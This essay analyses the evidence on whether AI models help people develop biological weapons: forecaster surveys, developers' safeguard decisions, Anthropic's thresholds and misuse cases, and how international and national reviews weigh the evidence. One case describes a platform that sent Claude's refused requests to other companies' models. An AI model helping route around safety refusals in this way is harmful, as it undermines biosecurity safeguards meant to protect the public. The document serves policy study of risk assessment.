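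These errors make the estimate of 1.5 per cent hard to interpret. When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters before the trial's results came out, o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk fivefold. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. This suggests that experts may find a benchmark result more alarming when they imagine it than after it has happened, although the two surveys had different samples and so do not prove that anyone changed their mind.

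The forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately did not have a very different view of the overall danger. Parry and colleagues picked out the top 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18 per cent before they learned the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 per cent for the whole sample. Within that sample, the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, and people who see each other's answers tend to converge whether or not they are right.

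None of the 15 was a virologist, and virologists as a group had overestimated the novices most, though this may have been chance. The people who red-team models for dangerous biology are usually specialists of this kind. They are well placed to judge whether an answer is correct, but their record gives less reason to trust their judgment of what a beginner could do with it.

Waiting will not settle which estimate of the outbreak risk is right, because ten years without such an outbreak would be only about 1.13 times as likely at an annual risk of 0.3 per cent as at 1.5 per cent. Researchers can therefore realistically check only forecasts of the intermediate steps, such as trial results and benchmark scores.

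Even so, a numerical forecast is more useful than an opinion poll. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70 per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. An expert who thinks the risk has risen by a tenth and one who thinks it has risen tenfold could both agree with that statement.

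### How developers turned evidence into decisions in 2025

Developers have to decide what to do before this uncertainty is resolved. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models had come close enough to a biological capability threshold to require action.

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May with what it calls level 3 safeguards, which include measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists the evidence, including the trial of acquisition planning, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and several benchmarks, among them LAB-Bench. Anthropic could not rule out from this evidence that the model had reached the level of ability for which it had promised the safeguards. It later called its use of them "a precautionary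 decision".

In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having "High" capability in biology. This label is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but had chosen to apply the label's safeguards anyway.

Google DeepMind reported in August that its model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company sets its alerts below the capability threshold to give itself time to prepare before a model crosses it.

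The three companies made different claims. Anthropic could not rule out that its model had a dangerous ability, OpenAI had no proof that its model had one, and Google DeepMind thought its model was getting close to having one. None said that a model had enabled a novice to make a weapon, or that a model probably could.

### Why a company might act on a small probability

A company that cannot rule out a danger may be right to act even if it thinks the danger unlikely. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability. Let C be the cost of strong safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from leaving them out when they were needed. If the safeguards work, applying them is the better choice when

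p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If the loss would be 19 times the cost, the company should act whenever p is above 5 per cent. If the loss would be 99 times the cost, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Safeguards that prevented only half of the loss would raise the second threshold to about 2 per cent. A company can therefore have good reason to protect a model as though it were dangerous, even if it believes the model is almost certainly harmless.

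However, biology safeguards also block legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on that model by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company that makes such a change may have revised its view of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate research without learning anything new about the danger.

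The three companies have not published values for p, C or L, and may never have estimated them, so nobody can infer the evidence from the decision. Two companies that both estimated p at 3 per cent would act differently if one set its threshold at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

### Counting the same tests twice

When a company says it "could not rule out" dangerous help, it bases that conclusion largely on benchmarks, trials and red-teaming. An assessor who has already counted those results would be counting them twice by treating the conclusion as further evidence that AI is dangerous. The conclusion otherwise reflects only the company's own caution, which is not evidence about the model.

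The error can be large. In the earlier benchmark example, a pass raised an assessor's estimate that a model was dangerous from 20 to 28 per cent. Suppose the developer sees the same pass and announces that it can't rule out the danger. If the assessor treats this as a second, independent result of equal strength, the estimate rises to 39 per cent. If three developers run the same benchmark on similar models and all make the announcement, counting each one this way raises the estimate to 61 per cent. If the announcements were based only on that benchmark, the estimate should stay at 28 per cent.

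A developer's decision is itself some evidence, because the company has seen red-team conversations and test results that it did not publish. An outsider can give the decision some weight, but only by estimating how alarming those results must have been to change it, since a very cautious company might have acted without them.

Double counting can also make a model look safer. When a company announces that a model is below a threshold, the announcement mostly repeats the results of the tests behind it, and the company's interest in releasing the model may have influenced its judgement.

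### Anthropic's higher threshold in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

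Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 mainly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that level. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

An outside review by MCNAIR found that most of the case for the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance in red-teaming. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May, more than three months before it released Mythos 5.1. Because the conclusion relied so heavily on what red-teamers failed to find, the model could have had abilities that they missed.

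Anthropic also changed the wording of the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic dates the new version of its policy to 26 May 2026. The following month it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, although without its safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

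Under the old wording, that degree of help might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and the old wording was vague, since a good textbook also assists a team of experts. But someone comparing Anthropic's judgements over time cannot assume that "not CB-2" meant the same thing in April and June.

In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision because the improvement over earlier models was small. But he objects that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have crossed the threshold, and he doubts that its method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

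The weaknesses that kept these models below CB-2 may matter less to trained users. A team with its own experts can discard the model's bad ideas and use its literature reviews. Anthropic's finding that a model can't replace scarce specialists therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit for people who already have some of that expertise.

### Five cases of scientists using Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most direct public evidence on how trained people use these models for dual-use research. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

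| Case | Research | Safeguards | Help that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked the original requests | Later, editing of research documents |
| 2 | Planning for work on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Limited the scientist to older, weaker models | Data analysis, ideas and study design |
| 3 | A grant application on how some viruses evade immune defences | Did not block it | A complete draft in about an hour |
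| 4 | Design of molecules based on animal venoms, with medical aims | Mostly did not block it | A database and design software |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block it | Computational research and progress reports |

By design, the safeguards let through most of the work in the last two cases. Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known weapons, but the users in these cases were trained scientists studying new molecules that might become medicines. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone cannot handle such research, because the same request can come from someone developing a painkiller or a poison.

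Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, but it was suspicious partly because they concealed information. All five gained access from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, or through intermediaries that hid who they were. The scientist in the fifth case also asked Claude to keep the identity of some molecules vague in official reports. Another reason for suspicion was that the first project was due to take place at a military institute.

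Concealment is weak evidence of harmful intent. Anyone using Claude from a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location, even for ordinary research. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Vague descriptions in a progress report might hide a weapons project, but they might also protect unpublished results from competitors.

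It is also unknown how much the scientists gained. In the third case, Claude probably saved the scientist a good deal of writing, because an hour is very little time to draft a grant application with a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan. But the scientist may have been able to write a similar application without help, and writing one is not the same as running the experiment. Anthropic estimates that the uplift in the second case was limited and mainly clerical, but its account of the help includes designing the study and deciding which experiments to prioritise, which most scientists would not call clerical work.

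The second case also can't show what a stronger model would have contributed, because safeguards blocked the scientist from using Anthropic's best models. In the first case, the scientists used Claude through a platform that began sending requests to other companies' models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude, but not what help they get elsewhere or what they later do in the laboratory.

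Anthropic presented the cases as evidence of dual-use research by state-linked institutions of concern, and explicitly not as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. It banned the accounts, but much of the work had already gone ahead with Claude's help. Some news coverage went further than this evidence. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* implies that the scientists may have been building weapons and that Anthropic stopped them.

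These cases are better understood as evidence of exposure than as the incidents and near-misses at the top of SecureBio's ranking, because nobody is known to have attempted an attack. Scientists with laboratories, training and access to dangerous organisms want to use these models, and some go to considerable trouble to do so. The lack of a laboratory trial with trained biologists is a more serious gap because such people are already using AI for this kind of work.

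### How far to trust what developers report

Only developers can see how people use their products, and outsiders need a developer's permission to test unreleased models or versions that don't refuse requests. Assessors who ignored everything developers report about themselves would lose the September cases, most trials with trained biologists and nearly all red-teaming of new models.

Developers also have a motive to find that a model has not crossed a threshold, because they earn money by releasing models. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide what to publish. Anthropic describes its own policy as voluntary, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

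A company may also benefit from making its models look dangerous, because warning about a model's abilities also advertises them. In the September report, Anthropic argued that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic runs such a programme itself, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for the version with looser safeguards. The argument may well be right, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest.

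Since the bias could go either way, readers can judge a claim better by asking who could check it and whether it helps the company than by discounting every alarming or reassuring claim. Anthropic reported that the toxin research went largely unimpeded, and that the operator of the platform in the first case regained access within days of being banned. Both facts are embarrassing for the company, so they are more credible than its estimate that the uplift in the second case was limited, which is reassuring and which outsiders can't verify.

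Outside testers provide a partial check, but the developer sets the terms. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, in an evaluation of AI research rather than biology. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. Such review can correct mistakes and protect sensitive details, but it can also soften criticism, and readers who see only the final version cannot tell what was changed.

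Testing after release depends less on the developer's cooperation. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of public models with 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, a change that a report published on the day of release could not have included.

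## How the international reports combined the evidence

Officials who want to know what this evidence shows overall are more likely to read a review than a system card. Two international groups have written such reviews for governments. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The other is a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

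### How the finding changed from 2024 to 2026

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published by Bengio's group in May 2024, found no strong evidence that the AI systems of the time made biological weapons easier to obtain, but it did not rule out larger threats in future. RAND and OpenAI had published their trials a few months earlier, and neither had found a significant effect. The report's finding was accurate, but researchers had not yet looked very hard for such evidence. RAND's trial had only twelve teams, and OpenAI's had 25 people in each group.

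The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and expressed more concern. New models could write technical plans that compared well with those of experts with PhDs, although their practical value to novices remained uncertain. Much of the new evidence came from OpenAI's tests of its model o1, and OpenAI had raised its rating of biological risk from low to medium. The wording changed mainly because models had become better at answering questions, and much less because of evidence that people did better work with them.

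Over the next few months, SecureBio reported that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on its test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced precautions for a new model. Bengio's group decided that a yearly report was too slow and began publishing short updates. In the foreword to the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) wrote that recent advances "create new challenges across biological risks", cyber security and the oversight of AI. This statement identifies areas of concern but does not indicate how large the risk is. The Australian government's summary of the update, *First key update* (2025), lists three key findings, none about biology.

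A further update in November covered safeguards, the companies' main response to the biological risk. In it, Bengio (2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) warned that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

In the second full edition, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave seven pages to biological and chemical risks. They headed their passage on trials "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed". The change from no strong evidence to mixed evidence depends on one experiment, Anthropic's trial of acquisition planning with Claude Opus 4. Without it, the passage would include uplift results from only the two trials that already existed in May 2024.

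### "Mixed" evidence and "substantially more" help

Bengio and colleagues' second statement about uplift sounds quite different. In a passage on developments since January 2025, they write that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can provide "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

The two statements are compatible, because "mixed" describes all the trials since 2024 while "substantially more" describes only the newer evidence. But quoting only one of them will mislead readers. The table lists the sources for these and related statements.

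| Statement in the 2026 edition | Sources cited | What the sources tested |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave "substantial assistance" on proxy tasks for acquiring a weapon | Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 | People planning with and without AI |
| Earlier trials found little or no effect | RAND and OpenAI, both 2024 | People writing plans or answers with and without AI |
| AI can give "substantially more" help than the internet alone | Opus 4 card, OpenAI's o1 card, SecureBio's virology test | People in Anthropic's trial; otherwise mainly models alone |
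| Novices can find and use information faster with AI | Opus 4 card | People planning with and without AI |
| AI can supply some tacit knowledge | o1 card, SecureBio's virology test | Mainly models alone |
| The best models approach or exceed experts on a range of benchmarks | Cards from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Models alone |

The phrase "real-world uplift" could easily mislead a newcomer into thinking that some novices had succeeded at laboratory work and others had failed. Bengio and colleagues use "real-world" for studies that compare how well people do a task with and without AI, even if the task is done on paper. The word "mixed" is based on three trials, and participants in all three wrote plans or answers and did no laboratory work.

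The evidence for "substantially more" is also narrower than it sounds. Of the three sources, only the Opus 4 card describes a trial that compared people with and without AI, so "controlled studies" refers to only one trial, Anthropic's. OpenAI's o1 card mainly reports how well the model itself answered questions, and it dates from December 2024, so it was not a development since the January 2025 edition. SecureBio's test compares AI with the internet in one sense, because the virologists whom o3 outscored could search the web, but no newcomer used o3 in that test.

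Bengio and colleagues discount the two older trials because they were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and quickly became outdated. The last reason is strong because the models had improved greatly. The complaint about size applies at least as much to Anthropic's trial, whose groups were less than half the size of OpenAI's.

The main weakness of Anthropic's trial, more than its size, is that it scored written plans without showing whether people could carry them out. If the margins Anthropic reports are 95 per cent intervals, the gap between the Opus 4 and control groups is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger version of the same trial would probably confirm that people with Claude write higher-scoring plans, but it would have the same weakness.

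Bengio and colleagues mention that the model in Anthropic's trial had no relevant safeguards. But they do not list safeguards among the possible reasons why the older trials found so little uplift, although one of RAND's chatbots refused many of its users' questions.

### Eight citations of one system card

Bengio and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 4 card in eight places in the biology section. In five of them it appears alongside other sources:

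- the statement that several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices
- the statement that AI can give detailed instructions and troubleshoot laboratory errors
- a chart of models' scores against those of experts
- the statement that AI can help "substantially more" than the internet alone
- the observation that chemical risks have received less testing than biological ones

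The card is the only source in the other three places. One explains why Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, for which Anthropic is the natural source. The other two concern AI's effect on people: the result of the acquisition trial, and the statement that novices can find and put together information faster with AI than by searching the internet. Anthropic's trial scored the plans that people wrote within two days, so it is more direct evidence that AI helps people write better plans than that it helps them work faster. OpenAI's 2024 trial measured speed and found no gain.

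Citing one document eight times is reasonable if it contains several kinds of evidence, as this one does. But its trial, benchmarks and red-teaming all concern Anthropic's models, so a mistake in how Anthropic tested them could affect several of the eight statements. Readers would have to compare reference numbers to notice that the statements share a source.

The statement about developers' safeguards has a broader base of five system or model cards, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. These are not five independent findings either, because the companies run overlapping tests on similar models. Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem. If n measurements of the same thing have errors with a correlation of r, they are worth about

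n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent measurements. With five measurements and an invented correlation of 0.6, the answer is about 1.5.

The 2026 edition mentions the developers' decisions more often than any other evidence on biology. They appear in the list of key developments, the executive summary, the introduction and several parts of the biology section. A box in that section describes each company's position separately. The shorter accounts combine these positions into a statement that multiple developers could not rule out the danger, which fits Anthropic's position better than those of the other two companies.

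### A chart built on developers' figures

The chart shows the best score any AI system had achieved on each of several benchmarks over time, as a percentage of the expert baseline. Bengio and colleagues conclude from it that the best models now approach or exceed expert performance on a range of tests. All the data come from four documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The section cites two independent sources, SecureBio's virology test and *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Justen, but the chart uses neither. Both agree with the chart's overall direction, so its main message is probably right. Its exact values are less certain. For instance, Reed and colleagues found that Google published no human scores with its Gemini 2.5 Pro results, so any comparison of that model with experts needs a baseline from another source.

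The chart also favours high scores because its line shows the best result so far, which can rise but never fall. Suppose ten models have the same ability, and chance moves each one's score by about three percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be between four and five points above the models' true level, and the line will stay there until another model scores higher.

Giving a model's score as a percentage of an expert baseline can also make the model sound more reliable than it is. On this scale, o3's result on the virology test would be 198 per cent, although it got more than half of the questions wrong.

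### What the 2026 edition discloses

Readers can check which sources come from AI companies because Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every source that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Of the 74 references that first appear in the biology section, 13 have an asterisk. The share is much higher for some of the central statements. For example, five of the seven sources for the statement that AI can give instructions and troubleshoot errors are AI companies' system or model cards.

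The asterisk shows who wrote a source but not who paid for it. The Frontier Model Forum's publications have none, even though its members are AI companies. A trial those companies funded through the Forum would not get one either if most of its authors worked elsewhere. The executive summary and the key points at the start of the section have no citations, so anyone who reads only those parts will not see the asterisks.

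Bengio and colleagues also note that few studies measure AI's effect on actual weapons development, and that developers report their results in varying detail or withhold them. Most evaluations test one tool at a time, although an attacker might combine several. They conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The 2026 edition covered evidence published before December 2025, and noted that the results of a trial with novices, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, were not yet available. Hong and colleagues published what appears to be that trial 15 days after the edition came out, and Zhang and colleagues published their computer-based trial the same month. Any cut-off date can exclude important results published soon afterwards, but because the edition mentioned the novice trial, readers at least knew that an important result was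 coming.

The organisations that reviewed a draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Deloitte, which had graded Anthropic's trial. Such reviewers can catch errors in descriptions of their own work, but they also have an interest in how that work is presented. The independent writing team had the final say, but readers cannot see which comments it accepted.

### What readers have to infer

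Hardy and colleagues divide weight-of-evidence assessment into assembling, weighing and integrating evidence. The 2026 edition assembles the evidence thoroughly and weighs some of it, but mostly leaves implicit how it was integrated. Bengio and colleagues never state which kind of evidence counts most. The key points at the start of the biology section include benchmark results and developers' precautions, but no trial results. The executive summary also leaves out the trials, so the evidence that bears most directly on uplift appears only in the body of the section.

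This emphasis is hard to reconcile with the edition's warning elsewhere that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. Unless biology is an exception, which the edition would need to explain, the benchmarks deserve less weight than their prominence suggests.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post by an author at the University of Virginia, had the same emphasis. It appeared on the day the edition was published. It describes the benchmark results and the companies' safeguards, and concludes that earlier concerns "have materialized into concrete developments". The post calls for more laboratory studies but leaves out the trials and the finding that evidence of uplift is mixed, even though its author had read beyond the summary. One post cannot show how most people read the edition.

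Where experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues usually report both views without judging which has the better evidence. For example, some experts argue that equipment, materials and complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices, while others argue that AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than the internet alone does. Two of the three sources for the first view date from 2014, long before chatbots. They are still good evidence that practical skill matters, but they cannot show how much of it AI can now replace. The source for "somewhat easier" is from 2024, so it also predates Anthropic's trial.

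It is also unclear which users the findings apply to. Most of the statements about uplift concern novices. Bengio and colleagues cite only one source for the debate over whether novices or experts benefit more, and it is from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It can explain why the type of attacker matters, but not which type gains more from today's models.

The same difficulty arises with specialised design tools, which people with scientific training can use best. Bengio and colleagues cite a study finding that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. They do not give the number of high-risk tools, but 61.5 per cent would fit 8 out of 13, so the percentage may sound more precise than it is. They also note that AI agents can now operate such tools for less skilled users. A novice with a capable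 agent might therefore gain some of an expert's options, but they report that there is little research on how much difference agents make.

The reports also use informal words for confidence, writing that AI "can" provide information, that studies "suggest" it helps, and that "substantial uncertainty" remains about the risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, ties such words to numbers, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. The biology findings have no such scale, so two officials could read the same sentence correctly and form estimates of 5 and 50 per cent.

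### Two statements from the UN panel

The UN panel has 40 members, including Bengio and three others who advised on the 2026 edition. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, before a global meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report's nearly 40 pages of text contain two direct statements about biological weapons (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It also lists biotechnology among fields where novices might misuse AI.

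At the end of a box about cyberattacks, the panel writes that the risks of advanced models include "potential assistance for private actors in the proliferation of biological or other threats". It attributes this to "recent evaluation standards", but the only source it cites is the October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report. That update is itself a review of research, so readers have to go through it to find any experiment behind the claim. Elsewhere the panel cites the February 2026 edition, which is newer and covers the biology more fully.

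The other statement appears without a source in a list of evidence gaps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that "studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying biological agents. It adds that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

"Studies show" is stronger than the wording of the 2026 edition, in which AI "can" lower barriers and the evidence of uplift is mixed. It also goes further than the trials published by July. Zhang and colleagues found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completing the core laboratory work. RAND's planning exercise, the closest thing to a test of deployment, found no benefit. The panel may have had other studies in mind, but it cited none,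 so readers cannot check them. The panel also placed the statement among topics on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", so a reader could fairly quote the same item as a firm finding or as an open question.

The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, which the panel takes to exclude chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. The panel's silence about state weapons programmes is therefore not evidence that AI offers them little help.

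The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans shorter briefs on pressing subjects. Its examples do not include biology, but the list is not final. The panel's next annual report will inform a second global meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the official page for its *Preliminary Report*.

### Why consensus and brevity favour "may"

The panel's report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. Such a consensus tends to favour statements about what is possible. Suppose the 40 members' estimates of the chance that current AI gives novices real help range from 2 to 70 per cent. All of them can accept that AI may help, but members on either side of 50 per cent would disagree about whether it probably does.

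Precise sentences also give people more to object to. If each of 40 members independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a sentence, all of them will accept it only about 13 per cent of the time. But if the group allows up to four objections, it will keep the sentence about 95 per cent of the time. How far consensus pushes writers towards vague wording therefore depends on how much dissent the group tolerates, which the term "broad consensus" does not specify.

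This pressure should be weaker for the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text and government-nominated experts gave only technical feedback. That freedom may be one reason the 2026 edition could call the evidence mixed and describe individual trials.

A short format has a similar effect. The panel covered seven broad subjects in nearly 40 pages. To report Anthropic's trial fairly, it would have needed to explain that the groups were small, the safeguards were off, the participants only wrote plans, and every plan still had critical failures. The phrase "potential assistance" is short and avoids all of those objections.

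Statements of possibility are useful as early warnings, but evidence hardly changes them. "AI may help novices" was true before the two trials of February 2026 and would have stayed true whatever the trials found. An official deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost needs at least a rough idea of whether the chance is nearer to 0.1 or 10 per cent.

Consensus and brevity cannot fully explain the lack of detail on biological weapons, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was specific about other subjects. It describes a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in the operating system OpenBSD, and gives detailed results from an experiment with nearly a thousand school students in Türkiye, in which one AI tutor improved practice scores by 48 per cent and another by 127 per cent. Finding a single flaw proves that a model can find flaws, and developers can publish the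 flaw once someone has fixed it. The tutoring experiment directly measured the outcome of interest, which was how well students did mathematics. Researchers on biological weapons cannot safely demonstrate the real ability or measure the real outcome, so the panel had no comparable result to report.

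## How government and national bodies combined the evidence

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report depend on research that others have published. Some national bodies can run tests themselves or commission a study of a narrower question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. In the United States, an expert committee advising the government wrote the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, publishes evaluations of individual models, such as its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model. These three bodies can appear to disagree when they have only asked different questions.

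| | AISI | National Academies | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can leading general-purpose models do, and how fast are they improving? | How much do AI tools trained on biological data help people design harmful agents? | How does GLM-5.2 compare with other models in ability and safeguards? |
| Evidence on biology | Its own benchmarks, protocol tests, trials with people and tests of safeguards | Published research and presentations by experts | Its own test of whether models answer sensitive questions |
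| Most prominent evidence | Models' scores compared with experts' | What existing tools can do, and what data exist to train better ones | General ability and cyber security |
| How it states confidence | Margins of error for many results, but none for the overall picture | Mostly flat statements of what tools can and cannot do | Margins of error, and words such as "probably" |
| What outsiders cannot see | Model names, details of high-risk tasks, most laboratory results | Classified information, which the committee did not use either | The biology questions |

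### How far AISI connects its results

AISI is well placed to connect the different kinds of evidence because it writes benchmark questions, tests how well models write laboratory instructions, and runs trials with people. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the December report as the institute's first public overview. The report covers two years of work on more than 30 models. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but no second edition appears to have come out in 2026.

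The simplest results come from more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent. The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher, which implies a top score of about 61 per cent. The best model therefore missed about four marks in ten, though AISI describes this performance as far beyond PhD-level expertise.

AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. An automated grader scored each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 meant something essential was missing. AISI then had selected protocols tried in a laboratory to check the scores. Few public studies do this much to check computer-based scores against physical work.

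The check is hard to weigh because AISI does not state how many protocols it tried, how it chose them or how many worked. If it tried five and all worked, the true success rate could still be as low as about 55 per cent. Who did the work also matters, since a trained scientist can fill gaps in the instructions that would stop a novice.

AISI's most direct public evidence of uplift is a trial in which non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure. People with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much AI raised the success rate depends on how often the control group succeeded, which AISI does not report. If 5 per cent of the control group succeeded, about 20 per cent of the AI group would have succeeded. If half of the control group succeeded, about 82 per cent of the AI group would have.

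AISI does not give the sample size either, but in a simple comparison of two equal groups, an interval this narrow would require at least 130 protocols in each group. That is far more than the planning trials by RAND, OpenAI or Anthropic could have produced. The estimate is close to the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for novices on other computer-based tasks. Since the two teams got similar results on different tasks, neither result is likely to be due to chance.

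The main remaining doubt is about grading. If AISI used its automated grader for these protocols too, it may have given higher scores to the complete and orderly text that chatbots produce, whether or not the instructions would work. Testing protocols from both groups in a laboratory would address this.

AISI reports no test in which the non-experts carried out the protocols they had written. It separately reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but gives no figures. AISI therefore connects models' scores to written protocols, and some written protocols to laboratory work, but does not publicly connect any of these to what a novice can do in a laboratory.

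AISI's executive summary makes the connection sound stronger by stating that models are up to 90 per cent better than experts at providing troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. That figure comes from an automated grader's scores for answers to written questions about common problems, so it does not measure help given during an experiment. In another test, which used questions about photographs like those a novice might send, a model outperformed experts for the first time in mid-2025. This ability would help only people who think to send a photograph, and many participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues never sent one.

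The summary also leaves out the protocol-writing trial, even though it is more direct evidence of uplift than the expert comparisons in the summary. AISI concludes in the body of the report that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". Its published evidence supports this conclusion well for finding information and writing plans, but much less well for laboratory work.

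### The National Academies' stage-by-stage reasoning

The National Academies' committee studied whether tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, could help someone design an agent capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic. Its scope excluded general chatbots and the trials by RAND and OpenAI.

The National Academies committee found few experiments that tested the risks of AI tools, so it reasoned from how biological engineering works. Engineers design something, build it, test it, learn from the result and repeat. The committee concluded that AI helps most with ideas and design. AI can also help people learn from results, but it does not necessarily make building and testing easier.

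The committee then considered three harmful uses, from simplest to most complex. It found that existing tools could design molecules such as toxins, though the harm would probably be local. Tools might predict some features relevant to making an existing pathogen more harmful, but they had serious limitations. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so.

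This argument relies heavily on the absence of data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over decades. A model is unlikely to learn a relationship that does not appear in any data, so a lack of data is a good reason to think an ability is absent. New data would be weaker evidence that the ability exists, because someone would still have to build a working model.

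The committee used this reasoning to recommend what it calls an "if-then" strategy. If researchers collect a certain kind of dataset, the government should watch for the matching ability in AI models. If the ability appears, the government should assess the risk and consider safeguards. This comes closer to explicitly integrating the evidence than anything in the International AI Safety Report, because readers can tell what new evidence would change the committee's view and what should happen next.

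A single new tool could make one of the committee's flat statements about what tools cannot do false. The statements also apply only to public knowledge, because a state weapons programme would not publish its datasets and the committee did not use classified information. The committee therefore said that its report was not a threat assessment. For assessing threats, it referred readers to a 2018 framework, which also considers how usable the result would be as a weapon, what resources the attackers would need and how well the harm could be mitigated.

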